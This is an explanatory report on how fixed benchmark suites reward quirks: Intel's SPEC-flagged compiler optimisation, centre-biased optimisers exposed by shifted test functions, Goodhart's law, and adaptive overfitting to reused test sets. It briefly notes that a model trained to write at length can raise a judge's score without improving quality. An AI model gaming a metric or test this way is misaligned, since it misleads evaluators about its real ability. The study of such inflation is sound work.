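# How fixed benchmark suites reward exploitable quirks, and how instance generation and transformed variants respond

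## What is a fixed benchmark suite, and what is an exploitable quirk?

A benchmark suite is a set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare algorithms, computers or AI models. Many suites are fixed, meaning that every system gets the same problems each time, so that scores from different dates and laboratories are comparable. But any finite set of problems has quirks, which are regularities that a system can exploit to score higher without getting better at the work the suite represents. Compiler writers, designers of search algorithms, builders of logic solvers and AI developers have all encountered this problem. The main responses are to generate new problems for each test and to alter existing problems in ways that ensure the correct answer is still known.

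### SPEC and the Intel compiler

A well-documented case comes from processor testing. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation, maintains standard tests for computers. Its SPEC CPU 2017 package contains 43 test programs in four suites. SPEC provides the source code, which testers run on their own machine after translating it into processor instructions with a program called a compiler, which they also supply. A better compiler raises the score on the same hardware, and SPEC accepts that as legitimate.

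In February 2024, SPEC added a note to well over 2,000 published results, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* both put the count above 2,600. In the note, SPEC ruled that the compiler, a version of Intel's oneAPI, had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a test program that converts XML documents into other formats, and that the optimisation had "narrow applicability". SPEC left the old results in its database but refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation.

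The news site Phoronix, which TechRadar quoted, estimated that the optimisation raised the integer "speed" score (the time to finish one copy of each program) by 9% and the integer "rate" score (throughput with many copies) by about 4%. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten test ratios (the tenth root of their product), so making one test k times as fast multiplies the overall score by k^(1/10). Since 1.09^10 is about 2.4 and 1.04^10 is about 1.5, xalancbmk alone would have had to run roughly 2.4 times as fast for the speed gain and 1.5 times as fast for the rate gain. One of the results that SPEC marked, for an xFusion server in March 2023, has an overall rate score of 282. Without a 4% gain it would be about 271.

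ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* gives a rough check of the optimisation's effect by comparing two servers. A newer Intel chip with higher clock speeds, tested with a later compiler that lacked the optimisation, beat its predecessor on nine of the ten tests but scored lower on xalancbmk. The servers came from different manufacturers, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

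The ruling is based on rule 1.4 of the 2017 suites, which requires a performance method to improve a class of programs larger than the suites themselves. A method with narrow applicability helps little besides the test. SPEC conceded in the same rule that it is sometimes hard to distinguish wide applicability from narrow.

SPEC has since tried to draw the line more exactly. SPEC (2026) released the successor suites on 5 May 2026, with Intel among the committee members. The new rules ban the "benchmark special", a method so narrowly tuned to a SPEC test that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real programs. SPEC rejects a method if a benchmark's name or file path triggers it, or if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's code, inputs or outputs. A method passes if it speeds up at least one independent real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten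 runs with the method on and off. If a method meets both the rejection and passing conditions, or neither, SPEC considers softer indicators, such as whether the method's preconditions would ever arise in ordinary software.

### Suites, instances and the systems under test

Benchmark suites in other fields have the same parts as SPEC's, which measure speed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks for language models and treated a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. GSM8K, for example, is a suite of grade-school mathematics word problems. The task is to answer the problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Hardly anyone cares about those particular problems except as a test of that reasoning.

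An instance is one concrete problem from a family. *Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance in numerical optimisation as a slight variation of a basic problem through translation, rotation or scaling. For example, x² has its minimum at 0, and translating it gives another instance, (x − 3)², with its minimum at 3. Questions can be varied in a similar way with a template, which leaves some values as variables. "Ana buys n pens at p pounds each; what does she pay?" is a template, and setting n = 4 and p = 3 gives an instance with the answer 12. An instance generator is a program that uses a random seed to choose such transformations or values.

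The systems under test are broadly either optimisers or trained systems. An optimiser is an algorithm that looks for the input at which a function is lowest or highest. Hill climbing, for example, repeatedly moves to the best neighbouring point. A trained system learns its behaviour from data, such as text for a language model or labelled emails for a spam filter. It can therefore learn the test itself from its data, while an optimiser normally has only what its designers put in. Finally, scoring code turns a system's output into a score. It can be as simple as a script that compares the final number in a response with the stored answer and awards 1 or 0.

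### When structure becomes a quirk

Any compiler that speeds up a common kind of loop is exploiting structure in programs, and there is nothing wrong with that. The same holds for every algorithm that does better than guesswork. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, gave this a precise form. Take a finite set of points and a finite set of possible values. An algorithm a visits m distinct points, choosing each in the light of the values it has already seen, and d is the ordered list of values it finds. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, summing over every possible function f,

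Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂).

Any measure of performance that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three points, A, B and C, each with value 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. An algorithm looks at A and finds 1. Of the four functions still possible, two have a 1 at B and two have a 0, and the same is true at C. The value at A therefore carries no information about where to look next, and no strategy can use it to search better. It follows that, averaged over all functions, hill descending finds maxima as well as hill climbing does.

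Practitioners do not face all functions with equal probability. Wolpert and Macready write P(f) for the probability that f is the problem at hand, and show that an algorithm's performance is an inner product that depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with P(f). Whether an algorithm is good therefore depends on the distribution of problems. They also warn against generalising from results on a few sample problems.

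This theorem is easily overinterpreted. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, points out that the great majority of possible functions are structureless noise that nobody wants to optimise, and that ordinary general-purpose algorithms may already suit the problems people do care about. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, summarise a sharper version, in which, if each function is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set of functions is closed under permutation. This means that any reshuffling of a function's values among the points gives another function in the set. Practical problem classes are unlikely to have that property. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) treats the theorem as inapplicable to continuous functions, though McDermott cites an objection to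 the proof behind that view. It is still true that when one algorithm beats another on some class of problems, it does so because the class has regularities that suit it.

Using a regularity is therefore not wrong in itself. However, a fixed suite replaces the P(f) that users face with its own distribution, and the score measures alignment with that distribution. A quirk is a regularity of the suite that helps the score but that the target problems lack. Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American mathematics examination that candidates sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make hand arithmetic easy, so results on AIME would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Whether this regularity is a quirk depends on what the score is used for. It isn't one for someone forecasting scores on next year's AIME, which will have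 easy numbers too.

Some suites differ from the target by design. BBOB, a widely used suite for numerical optimisers, pairs simple functions with distorted ones to show how an algorithm reacts to a particular difficulty. Kononova and colleagues argue that researchers misuse such a suite when they average results over it to pick the best algorithm, because the average favours algorithms that suit the suite's properties. Other suites have quirks because their builders used data that was easy to obtain. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so partly.

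Applying this definition requires knowing the target, which can be difficult. SPEC can time a compiler on other real programs, but someone who builds a test of "reasoning" may be unable to state which problems count as the outside world. Among the benchmark papers in the same review that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% relied on a contested definition, so a claim that some regularity in those benchmarks is a quirk can be contested on the same grounds.

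### Goodhart's law

Quirks would do limited damage if nobody optimized for the score. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Strathern later gave the point its familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be good when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect. Let G be the goal, here a system's real skill, and M the measure, here its score.

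In the regressional form, M equals G plus noise, so choosing the system with the highest M also favors systems that got lucky. If skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of skill is four times that of luck, a system that scores 10 points above average has an expected skill only 8 points above average. When a hundred near-identical models take one short test, much of the winner's lead comes from lucky guesses.

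The extremal form appears when optimisation pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds. Word problems may sort weak models by reasoning ability, but among models that solve nearly all of them, the remaining differences may come from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Many suites are in or near that range. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, so they barely separated the best systems. Saturation alone does not make a benchmark invalid, but it makes small differences between top scores weak evidence that one system is better.

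Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that also applies to benchmarks. If informative answers tend to be long, a developer who trains a model to write at length can raise a judge's score without improving quality. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims breaks the link between the score and the goal, as when a vendor who wants a high published figure builds a compiler that recognises the test program. According to Tom's Hardware, critics accused Nvidia in 2003 of doing something similar with its graphics driver for the 3DMark 2003 test.

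*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes these categories, calling "adversarial" too broad to be very useful and doubting that the regressional form is what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match Goodhart's original discussion. The categories are also hard to apply in practice because, as Ulurmak and Kurban stress, a symptom alone does not identify the form. A suspiciously high score is compatible with all four forms, and telling them apart takes evidence about the mechanism.

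Goodhart's law also doesn't determine how bad the outcome will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. When very large gaps are not rare, further optimisation can worsen performance on the goal.

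### Three routes to an undeserved score

In this report, a score is undeserved when it overstates how well a system will do on the target problems. Calling a score undeserved does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, because the overstatement can be unintentional.

One way a system can exploit a quirk is through a built-in bias that happens to match the suite. An optimiser that drifts towards the middle of the search space will look excellent on functions whose minimum lies there, even if it contains no information about the suite and its designer never thought about where the minimum was.

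Tuning and training carry information from the suite into the system. For example, a developer tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best score, or test questions appear in a language model's training text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that tuning can do harm even when no test item enters the training data, because repeated evaluation and tuning leak information from the benchmark into development decisions.

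Deliberate lookup goes further, because the system recognises a known problem and either returns a stored answer or switches to a special procedure for it. A logic solver, for example, could match an input file against a table of solved ones. SPEC bans name triggers and stored outputs to prevent this.

The Intel case falls somewhere between tuning and lookup. SPEC found that the compiler used prior knowledge of the test, which rules out a lucky fit, but its note describes a transformation of the program and doesn't mention stored answers. The note doesn't show whether Intel's engineers set out to target xalancbmk, because it gives neither the details of the transformation nor its history. One commenter on ServeTheHome's first report suggested that compilers naturally come to favour their benchmarks, because developers run every new version on the same regression tests before release.

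## How did optimisers come to win by favouring the centre of the search space?

Designers of numerical optimisers have long tested them on a small set of standard functions, most of which have their lowest point at zero, in the middle of the permitted range. Methods that favour the middle therefore have an advantage on these functions. This bias can come from a method's arithmetic, without any instruction to try the centre, and by 2022 it was common among new methods.

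### Test functions with the answer in the middle

The simplest of these functions is Sphere, the sum of squares x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ², which researchers often search between −100 and 100 in each coordinate. Rastrigin, Ackley and Griewank look much harder because they add ripples to a bowl-like shape, creating many local minima (points lower than their surroundings but not the lowest overall). Yet all four functions reach their minimum where every coordinate is 0.

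A method that does no searching and always returns the centre of the search space has an error of 0 on the 30-variable Sphere function, where error is the gap between the value it finds and the true minimum. Shifting the function by 20 in every coordinate keeps its shape but raises the method's error to 30 × 20² = 12,000.

The trick also works on functions other than Sphere. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) used 13 classic functions. Eight have their optimum exactly at zero, and another four have it within one unit of zero in each coordinate. Kůdela ran them with Differential Evolution, a well-established method from 1997 that makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing points to a third. On ten of those twelve functions, its average error after up to 50,000 evaluations was larger than the error of the centre point, which takes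 one evaluation.

Specialists knew about this weakness. *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (LaTorre, Molina and colleagues, 2020) calls optima near the centre one of the most typical sources of bias in comparisons, and points to suites with shifted optima that date back to 2005. But researchers kept using the classic unshifted benchmarks alongside those suites.

### How an update rule can favour zero

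The Grey Wolf Optimizer, published in 2014, is one of the most popular affected methods. It had 8,468 citations by June 2022, according to Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, who restate its rule without the wolves. The method keeps a population of candidate points and moves each one according to the three best. For a single coordinate, let x be the candidate's position and p the position of one of the three leaders. The method computes

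D = |2qp − x| and s = p − a(2r − 1)D,

where q and r are new random numbers between 0 and 1, and a falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run. It does this for each leader and moves the candidate to the average of the three values of s.

Without the factor 2q, D would be the distance between the candidate and the leader. If the whole population has gathered at one point, so that x = p, that distance is 0, but D is |2q − 1| × |p|, which can be anything up to |p|. The size of the next move therefore depends on how far the population is from zero. When a is 0.1, a population at 20 makes jumps of up to 2 units, while a population at 0.001 makes jumps of at most 0.0001. The method can therefore refine its answer to extreme precision early in the run if the population is near zero, but elsewhere it can do so only once a has become small.

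The same arithmetic pulls points towards zero. In the gathered case, the new coordinate is p multiplied by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this multiplication tends to shrink numbers. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. On Sphere, shrinking also lowers the function's value, so the shrunken points become the new leaders and the effect compounds. If the minimum is at 20, shrinking from there moves points away from it. Zero is the centre of the search space only because the usual ranges are symmetric about it. In a range from 0 to 200, the pull would be towards a corner.

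*Analysis of dependence of grey wolf optimizer to shift-transformations* (2024) proves that the Grey Wolf Optimizer is not shift-invariant. A method is shift-invariant if moving the function and all candidates by v, with the same random numbers, also moves the next candidates by v. In the Grey Wolf rule, the shift changes the quantity inside the absolute value by (2q − 1)v, which is zero only when q happens to be 0.5. Differential Evolution is shift-invariant because adding v to every point does not change the differences between them. In the paper's experiments on 20 functions with four sizes of shift, the Grey Wolf Optimizer usually found excellent solutions when the optimum was at or near zero. With large shifts it found much worse ones, and its moves were still large late in the run, as expected from the formula.

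Some rules are cruder. Kwok (2025), in *Further Commentary on the Sooty Tern Optimization Algorithm and Tunicate Swarm Algorithm*, points out that the Tunicate Swarm Algorithm ends each round by dividing every position by 1 + r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing counteracted them, ten such divisions would typically shrink a position to about 2% of its starting value.

An optimiser can come to favour the centre without its designers intending to exploit the suite. The Grey Wolf designers reported that their first version tended to get stuck in local minima, and Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that the designers added the random term a(2r − 1) in response. When the test functions have their minimum at zero, ordinary trial and error of this kind will tend to keep any change that helps the optimiser search there.

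### Kůdela's shift test

Kůdela told Brno University of Technology, his employer, that he had come across two earlier reports of the problem in individual publications before concluding that it was systemic. His 2023 paper measured how widespread it was. He ran 90 methods on the 13 functions in 30 dimensions, with at most 50,000 evaluations per run, and averaged the error over 20 runs. Then he shifted each function by 10% of its range, which on Sphere means 20 units in every coordinate, and repeated the runs. He counted every error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸, partly to avoid dividing by zero.

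For each function, Kůdela divided the shifted error by the unshifted error. If a method works equally well wherever the optimum is, this ratio should be about 1. He took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios and treated a value above 10 as confirmation of centre bias. The table gives some of the errors for three methods. LSHADE is a refined version of Differential Evolution, and the Runge Kutta Optimizer is a 2021 method named after a technique for solving differential equations.

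| Mean error, unshifted → shifted | Differential Evolution | LSHADE | Runge Kutta Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.038 → 0.026 | 10⁻⁸ → 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ → 0.0000013 |
| Rastrigin | 398 → 398 | 10.8 → 11.0 | 10⁻⁸ → 29.9 |
| Ackley | 1.53 → 1.44 | 0.00000024 → 0.00000026 | 10⁻⁸ → 2.86 |
| Schwefel 2.26 (F08) | 14,300 → 15,000 | 164 → 180 | 4,190 → 4,900 |
| Geometric mean of all 13 ratios | 0.97 | 1.03 | 73,600 |

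F08 works as a control because its optimum is at about 421 in every coordinate, in a range from −500 to 500, so a pull towards zero gives no advantage even before the shift. If shifting made functions harder in general, F08 should become harder too. But the Runge Kutta Optimizer's ratio on F08 is only 1.17, compared with almost 3 billion on Rastrigin.

The shift also changes the ranking. The Runge Kutta Optimizer beats LSHADE on six of the 13 unshifted functions, ties on four and loses on three, so a paper could present it as the better method. It loses to LSHADE on all 13 shifted functions.

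Of the 90 methods, 47 exceeded the threshold. These included none of the 23 methods from before 2012 but 34 of the 39 from 2019 to 2022. Kůdela took his methods from the Python library mealpy and from MathWorks code repositories, so they are not a random sample of the literature. The 47 failures are also not independent of each other, since one group of three researchers was responsible for 20 of them.

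Selection is a plausible reason for the increase. A new method usually gets published because it beats older ones on standard functions, and an accidental pull towards zero makes that easy. Other designers then reuse the successful rule. For example, the Whale Optimization Algorithm combines the Grey Wolf rule with a Moth-Flame rule that is shift-invariant because it uses the plain distance |p − x|. Kůdela measured ratios of 889,000 for Grey Wolf, 1,870 for Whale and 0.17 for Moth-Flame, which fits this ancestry. The three algorithms share a lead author, so the difference is more likely to come from the formula than from a research group's habits.

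### Testing the test

The size of a large ratio means little, because it depends on the error floor. The Runge Kutta Optimizer's ratio on Rastrigin is 29.9 divided by 10⁻⁸. With a floor of 10⁻⁴, Kůdela's published errors would give a geometric mean of about 240 instead of 73,600, and with a floor of 0.01 it would be about 13. The method fails in each case, but the ratios are not evidence that one failing method is a thousand times more biased than another. The floor can also hide a bias, since a method that gets below 10⁻⁸ on both versions of a function receives a ratio of exactly 1.

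The threshold of 10 is a convention. The Bird Swarm Algorithm (10.9), the Jaya Algorithm (11.9) and the Mountain Gazelle Optimizer (12.8) narrowly fail, while Moth Search (8.4) and Brain Storm Optimization (7.9) narrowly pass, and another set of runs could easily change these verdicts. The overall finding depends less on the threshold, as 49 methods would fail at a threshold of 5 and 41 would still fail at 100. The geometric mean also limits the effect of extreme results. The Satin Bowerbird Optimizer had a ratio of almost 50,000 on one function, but its overall figure is only 3.95.

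The Memetic Algorithm scored 0.00168, so its errors were typically about 600 times smaller on the shifted functions. A pull towards the centre cannot explain this, so something else in the method or its code must respond to the location of the optimum.

A ratio near 1 doesn't indicate quality either. Differential Evolution did equally badly on both versions of Rastrigin, possibly because of its settings in the library, and the Runge Kutta Optimizer had smaller errors than it on 11 of the 13 shifted functions. Kůdela's table shows that methods with centre bias get inflated scores on centred functions, but it doesn't settle how good they are elsewhere. It therefore doesn't support his general conclusion that such methods are inherently incapable of being efficient and that further work on them is futile.

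The designers of the affected methods could have made that argument, but they seem not to have published a reply. The Runge Kutta designers had themselves complained, in the abstract of their 2021 paper, about rival methods with "biased verification methods on easy problems". Others have tried to repair the grey wolf optimiser. Tsai, in *Corrected grey wolf optimizer for continuous optimization*, removes the random factor inside D and the absolute value. *Analysis of dependence of grey wolf optimizer to shift-transformations* instead makes the method shift-invariant by measuring positions from a reference point that moves with the population, such as its centroid.

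### Structural bias

Kůdela's ratio compares scores, while another test instead records where a method ends up when the function gives it no guidance. Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2018), in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms*, define structural bias as an algorithm's inherent preference for certain parts of the search space. To detect it, they use an objective called f₀, which returns a random number between 0 and 1 regardless of which point is evaluated.

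If an algorithm samples N points uniformly across the space, f₀ gives each point the same chance, 1/N, of receiving the lowest value, so the location of the best point is also uniformly distributed. Over many runs, the best points of an unbiased method should therefore cover the space evenly, and any clustering must come from the method itself. Kononova and colleagues compare a biased algorithm to a tilted pinball machine, where the player has some influence but the balls keep rolling to the lower side. Their theory and experiments also indicate that a larger population, which designers often choose to search more widely, magnifies any structural bias.

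Structural bias is broader than centre bias, because an optimiser can also favour the edges of the search space or some other region. It also need not raise scores on centred functions. In *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance*, van Stein, Thomson and Kononova (2024) ran 435,456 configurations of CMA-ES on f₀. CMA-ES is a leading optimiser that samples from a bell-shaped distribution and adapts its shape to the best points so far. An automatic classifier labelled 82% of the configurations as biased towards the centre. A likely cause is that the samples form an ellipsoid, while the search space is a box with corners. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but in ten dimensions a ball fills only 0.25% of its box.

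Van Stein and colleagues then ran 56 of the most clearly classified configurations on 816 two-dimensional functions, built from four pairs of standard ones. For three of the four pairs, when the optimum was near the edge, the configurations biased towards the centre did best and those biased towards the edges did worse. This is probably because the edge-biased configurations move any point that leaves the box back to its boundary, where they sometimes got stuck. A bias seen on f₀ can therefore be harmless, or even have the opposite effect, once the function provides guidance, and the 82% figure is not evidence that CMA-ES's benchmark scores are inflated. In the Grey Wolf Optimizer, by contrast, the distance from zero affects every move, however informative the function is.

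Random objectives also have a limitation, because adaptive algorithms may not take reasonable steps on a function with nothing to learn, as Kudela, Bäck and van Stein (2026) warn in *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation*. They tested 120 algorithms that look for trade-offs between competing goals, using 11 problems with random objectives. Many of the algorithms were clearly biased, but the biases towards the edges were stronger and more varied than those towards the centre. Shifting the optimum away from the centre would not expose a bias towards the edges, and might reward it. It is still unknown how these biases affect scores on ordinary benchmarks.

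### Since 2022

No one seems to have repeated Kůdela's survey for methods published after 2022, so the current share of affected methods is unknown, but there are signs that the problem persists. Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) still count inadequate benchmarking and problem-specific overfitting among the field's core problems. The reading list in PyPop's *Reference*, the documentation of an optimisation library, includes 2024 and 2025 critiques of individual methods, one with structural bias in its title.

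Older affected methods also remain in use. Harris Hawks Optimization, a 2019 method with a ratio of 162,000 in Kůdela's test, is popular in building design. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, compared it with ten other optimisers, allowing each 1,200 evaluations. On eight classic functions with 30 variables, Harris Hawks had the best average rank, 1.6. When Ambrosini shifted and rotated seven of the functions, Harris Hawks came last on all seven. Its median error on Rastrigin rose from 10.5 to 339. A program that chooses among several optimisers, including Harris Hawks, also dropped from an average rank of 2.5 to 9.9.

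Centre bias may not explain the whole drop, because rotation alone can hurt a method that searches along the coordinate axes. Ambrosini had also altered the Harris Hawks schedule for short runs, which turned out to make it worse. But results on the shifted and rotated functions were the better guide to performance on at least one design task. On a simulated office building with 22 design variables, Harris Hawks came last of the 11 on all three objectives: energy demand, overheating and daylight.

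## How much does repeated testing on one fixed set inflate scores?

A fixed test set can inflate scores even if it has no easily exploited pattern, such as an optimum at zero. Suppose a team trains fifty image classifiers, scores them on one set of test images, keeps the best, builds fifty variants of it and repeats. Part of each winner's lead comes from luck with those particular images, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the next round builds on that luck. The result is adaptive overfitting, the score inflation that comes from choosing or tuning systems by their results on the same test set. In theory it can be enormous. Researchers who have measured it have usually found about one percentage point or less, though small test sets allow more.

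### Systems fixed in advance

The simplest case has no feedback. A team fixes k systems before seeing any results and scores each on n randomly drawn test items. For one system, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

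ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of the truth. For 1,000 systems and δ = 0.05, ln(2k/δ) is about 10.6, so ε is about 0.023, or 2.3 points, with 10,000 test items and about 23 points with 100. The number of systems matters much less than the number of items, since testing a million systems on 10,000 items would raise ε only to 3.0 points.

The formula gives an upper bound, and chance alone can produce results fairly close to it. If 1,000 systems all had a true accuracy of 50% and made their errors independently, the best score on 100 items would typically be about 66%.

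### What feedback adds

The bound fails once results influence the next attempt. On a true-or-false test with 100 questions and exact scores reported, a contestant can submit random answers, then change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After 101 submissions the contestant has a perfect score but would still average 50% on new questions by guessing, so the inflation is 50 points. The bound for 101 fixed systems is about 20 points.

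*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs far fewer submissions per question. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. The lists kept are right slightly more than half the time on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 questions, the vote should score about 61% on the test and 50% on new questions. For 1,000 systems fixed in advance, the bound on inflation would be 3.6 points. Inflation from the attack grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of questions, whereas the bound for fixed systems grows like √(ln k/n).

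Dwork and colleagues had already studied the general problem of accurately answering a long series of questions about one dataset when each may depend on earlier answers. They proposed adding noise to the answers. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), this allows quadratically more questions in the worst case than reporting raw scores does. But other theorists showed that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can stay accurate for many more than n² such questions.

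Blum and Hardt avoid that limit by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their method, the Ladder, reports only the best score so far. If a submission beats the record by more than a set margin, the host publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the host repeats the old record, and the contestant learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than the margin. With a margin of one point, there can be at most about 100 new records, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and so the number of different systems a contestant could end up submitting. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed systems to this larger but still limited set of possible submissions, and get a worst-case error of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

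In their test of the majority-vote attack, the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance, while near-exact scores became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a machine learning contest website, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's usual method. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents another attack and an improved algorithm.

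### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new images from the collection behind CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, the photo site that had supplied ImageNet. Then they ran existing classifiers on both the old and new images.

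Image classifiers scored 3 to 15 points lower on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on a new ImageNet test set. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, so chance cannot explain the drops, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Classifier | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 → 1 |
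| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 → 24 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 → 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. If later classifiers had owed their gains to tuning on the old test images, those gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. They could not rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. A harder test also spreads out scores crowded near 100%, which could hide a small shrinkage in the gains.

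The experiment tests whether scores depend on luck with particular images. It would not detect a quirk of the collection procedure, such as a typical style of Flickr photograph, because the new test sets would have the same quirk.

Part of the drop was an artefact. Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the old and new ImageNet images by selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that an image shows its labelled object. They had about ten annotators per image, so the measurements were noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the resulting error with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the rigged ones, but another ten flips would show that they don't. Similarly,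 the pool of Flickr candidates contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did, and some of them got a high selection frequency by luck.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured selection frequency with 40 annotators per image. It averaged 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. Correcting for this difference explained all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The unexplained 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from other differences between the images, and their data cannot separate the two.

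### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison, because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores determine the winner. A large gap between the two therefore suggests adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

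Most competitions showed little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the possible effect was typically below one point of accuracy. Most of the outliers had very small test sets or non-random splits. In one competition on decoding brain activity, for example, the organisers divided the data by human subject, so the public and private parts differed systematically.

The study covers far more kinds of data and models than the two image benchmarks do, but Kaggle's rules may have helped limit overfitting. Contestants can submit only a limited number of times, and they know that overfitting to the public part of the test set will lower their final ranking. Researchers who tune on a public benchmark face no such final test.

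### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed searches over hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. They found no overfitting from the search itself in about 60% of runs. Neural networks were more prone to it than most other methods. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe the overfitting in that study as usually mild but sometimes severe enough that the search selects settings that generalise worse than simple defaults.

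Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on test data raises reported scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 models with random settings, then picked one by its validation score and one by its test score. Picking by test score rather than validation score raised the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.1 to 0.2 points, depending on the type of network. On MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs for paraphrase detection, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it added nothing, nearly always because both methods picked the same model. The gain on CIFAR-10 was spurious, since it disappeared on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected.

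Rankings again changed little when every network was tuned the same way. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two. Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. But comparisons can be misleading when only some researchers do this. BERT-base, a language model, came seventh of eight on MRPC with 82.3% after proper tuning. Its test-tuned score of 83.8% would have put it fifth among properly tuned rivals.

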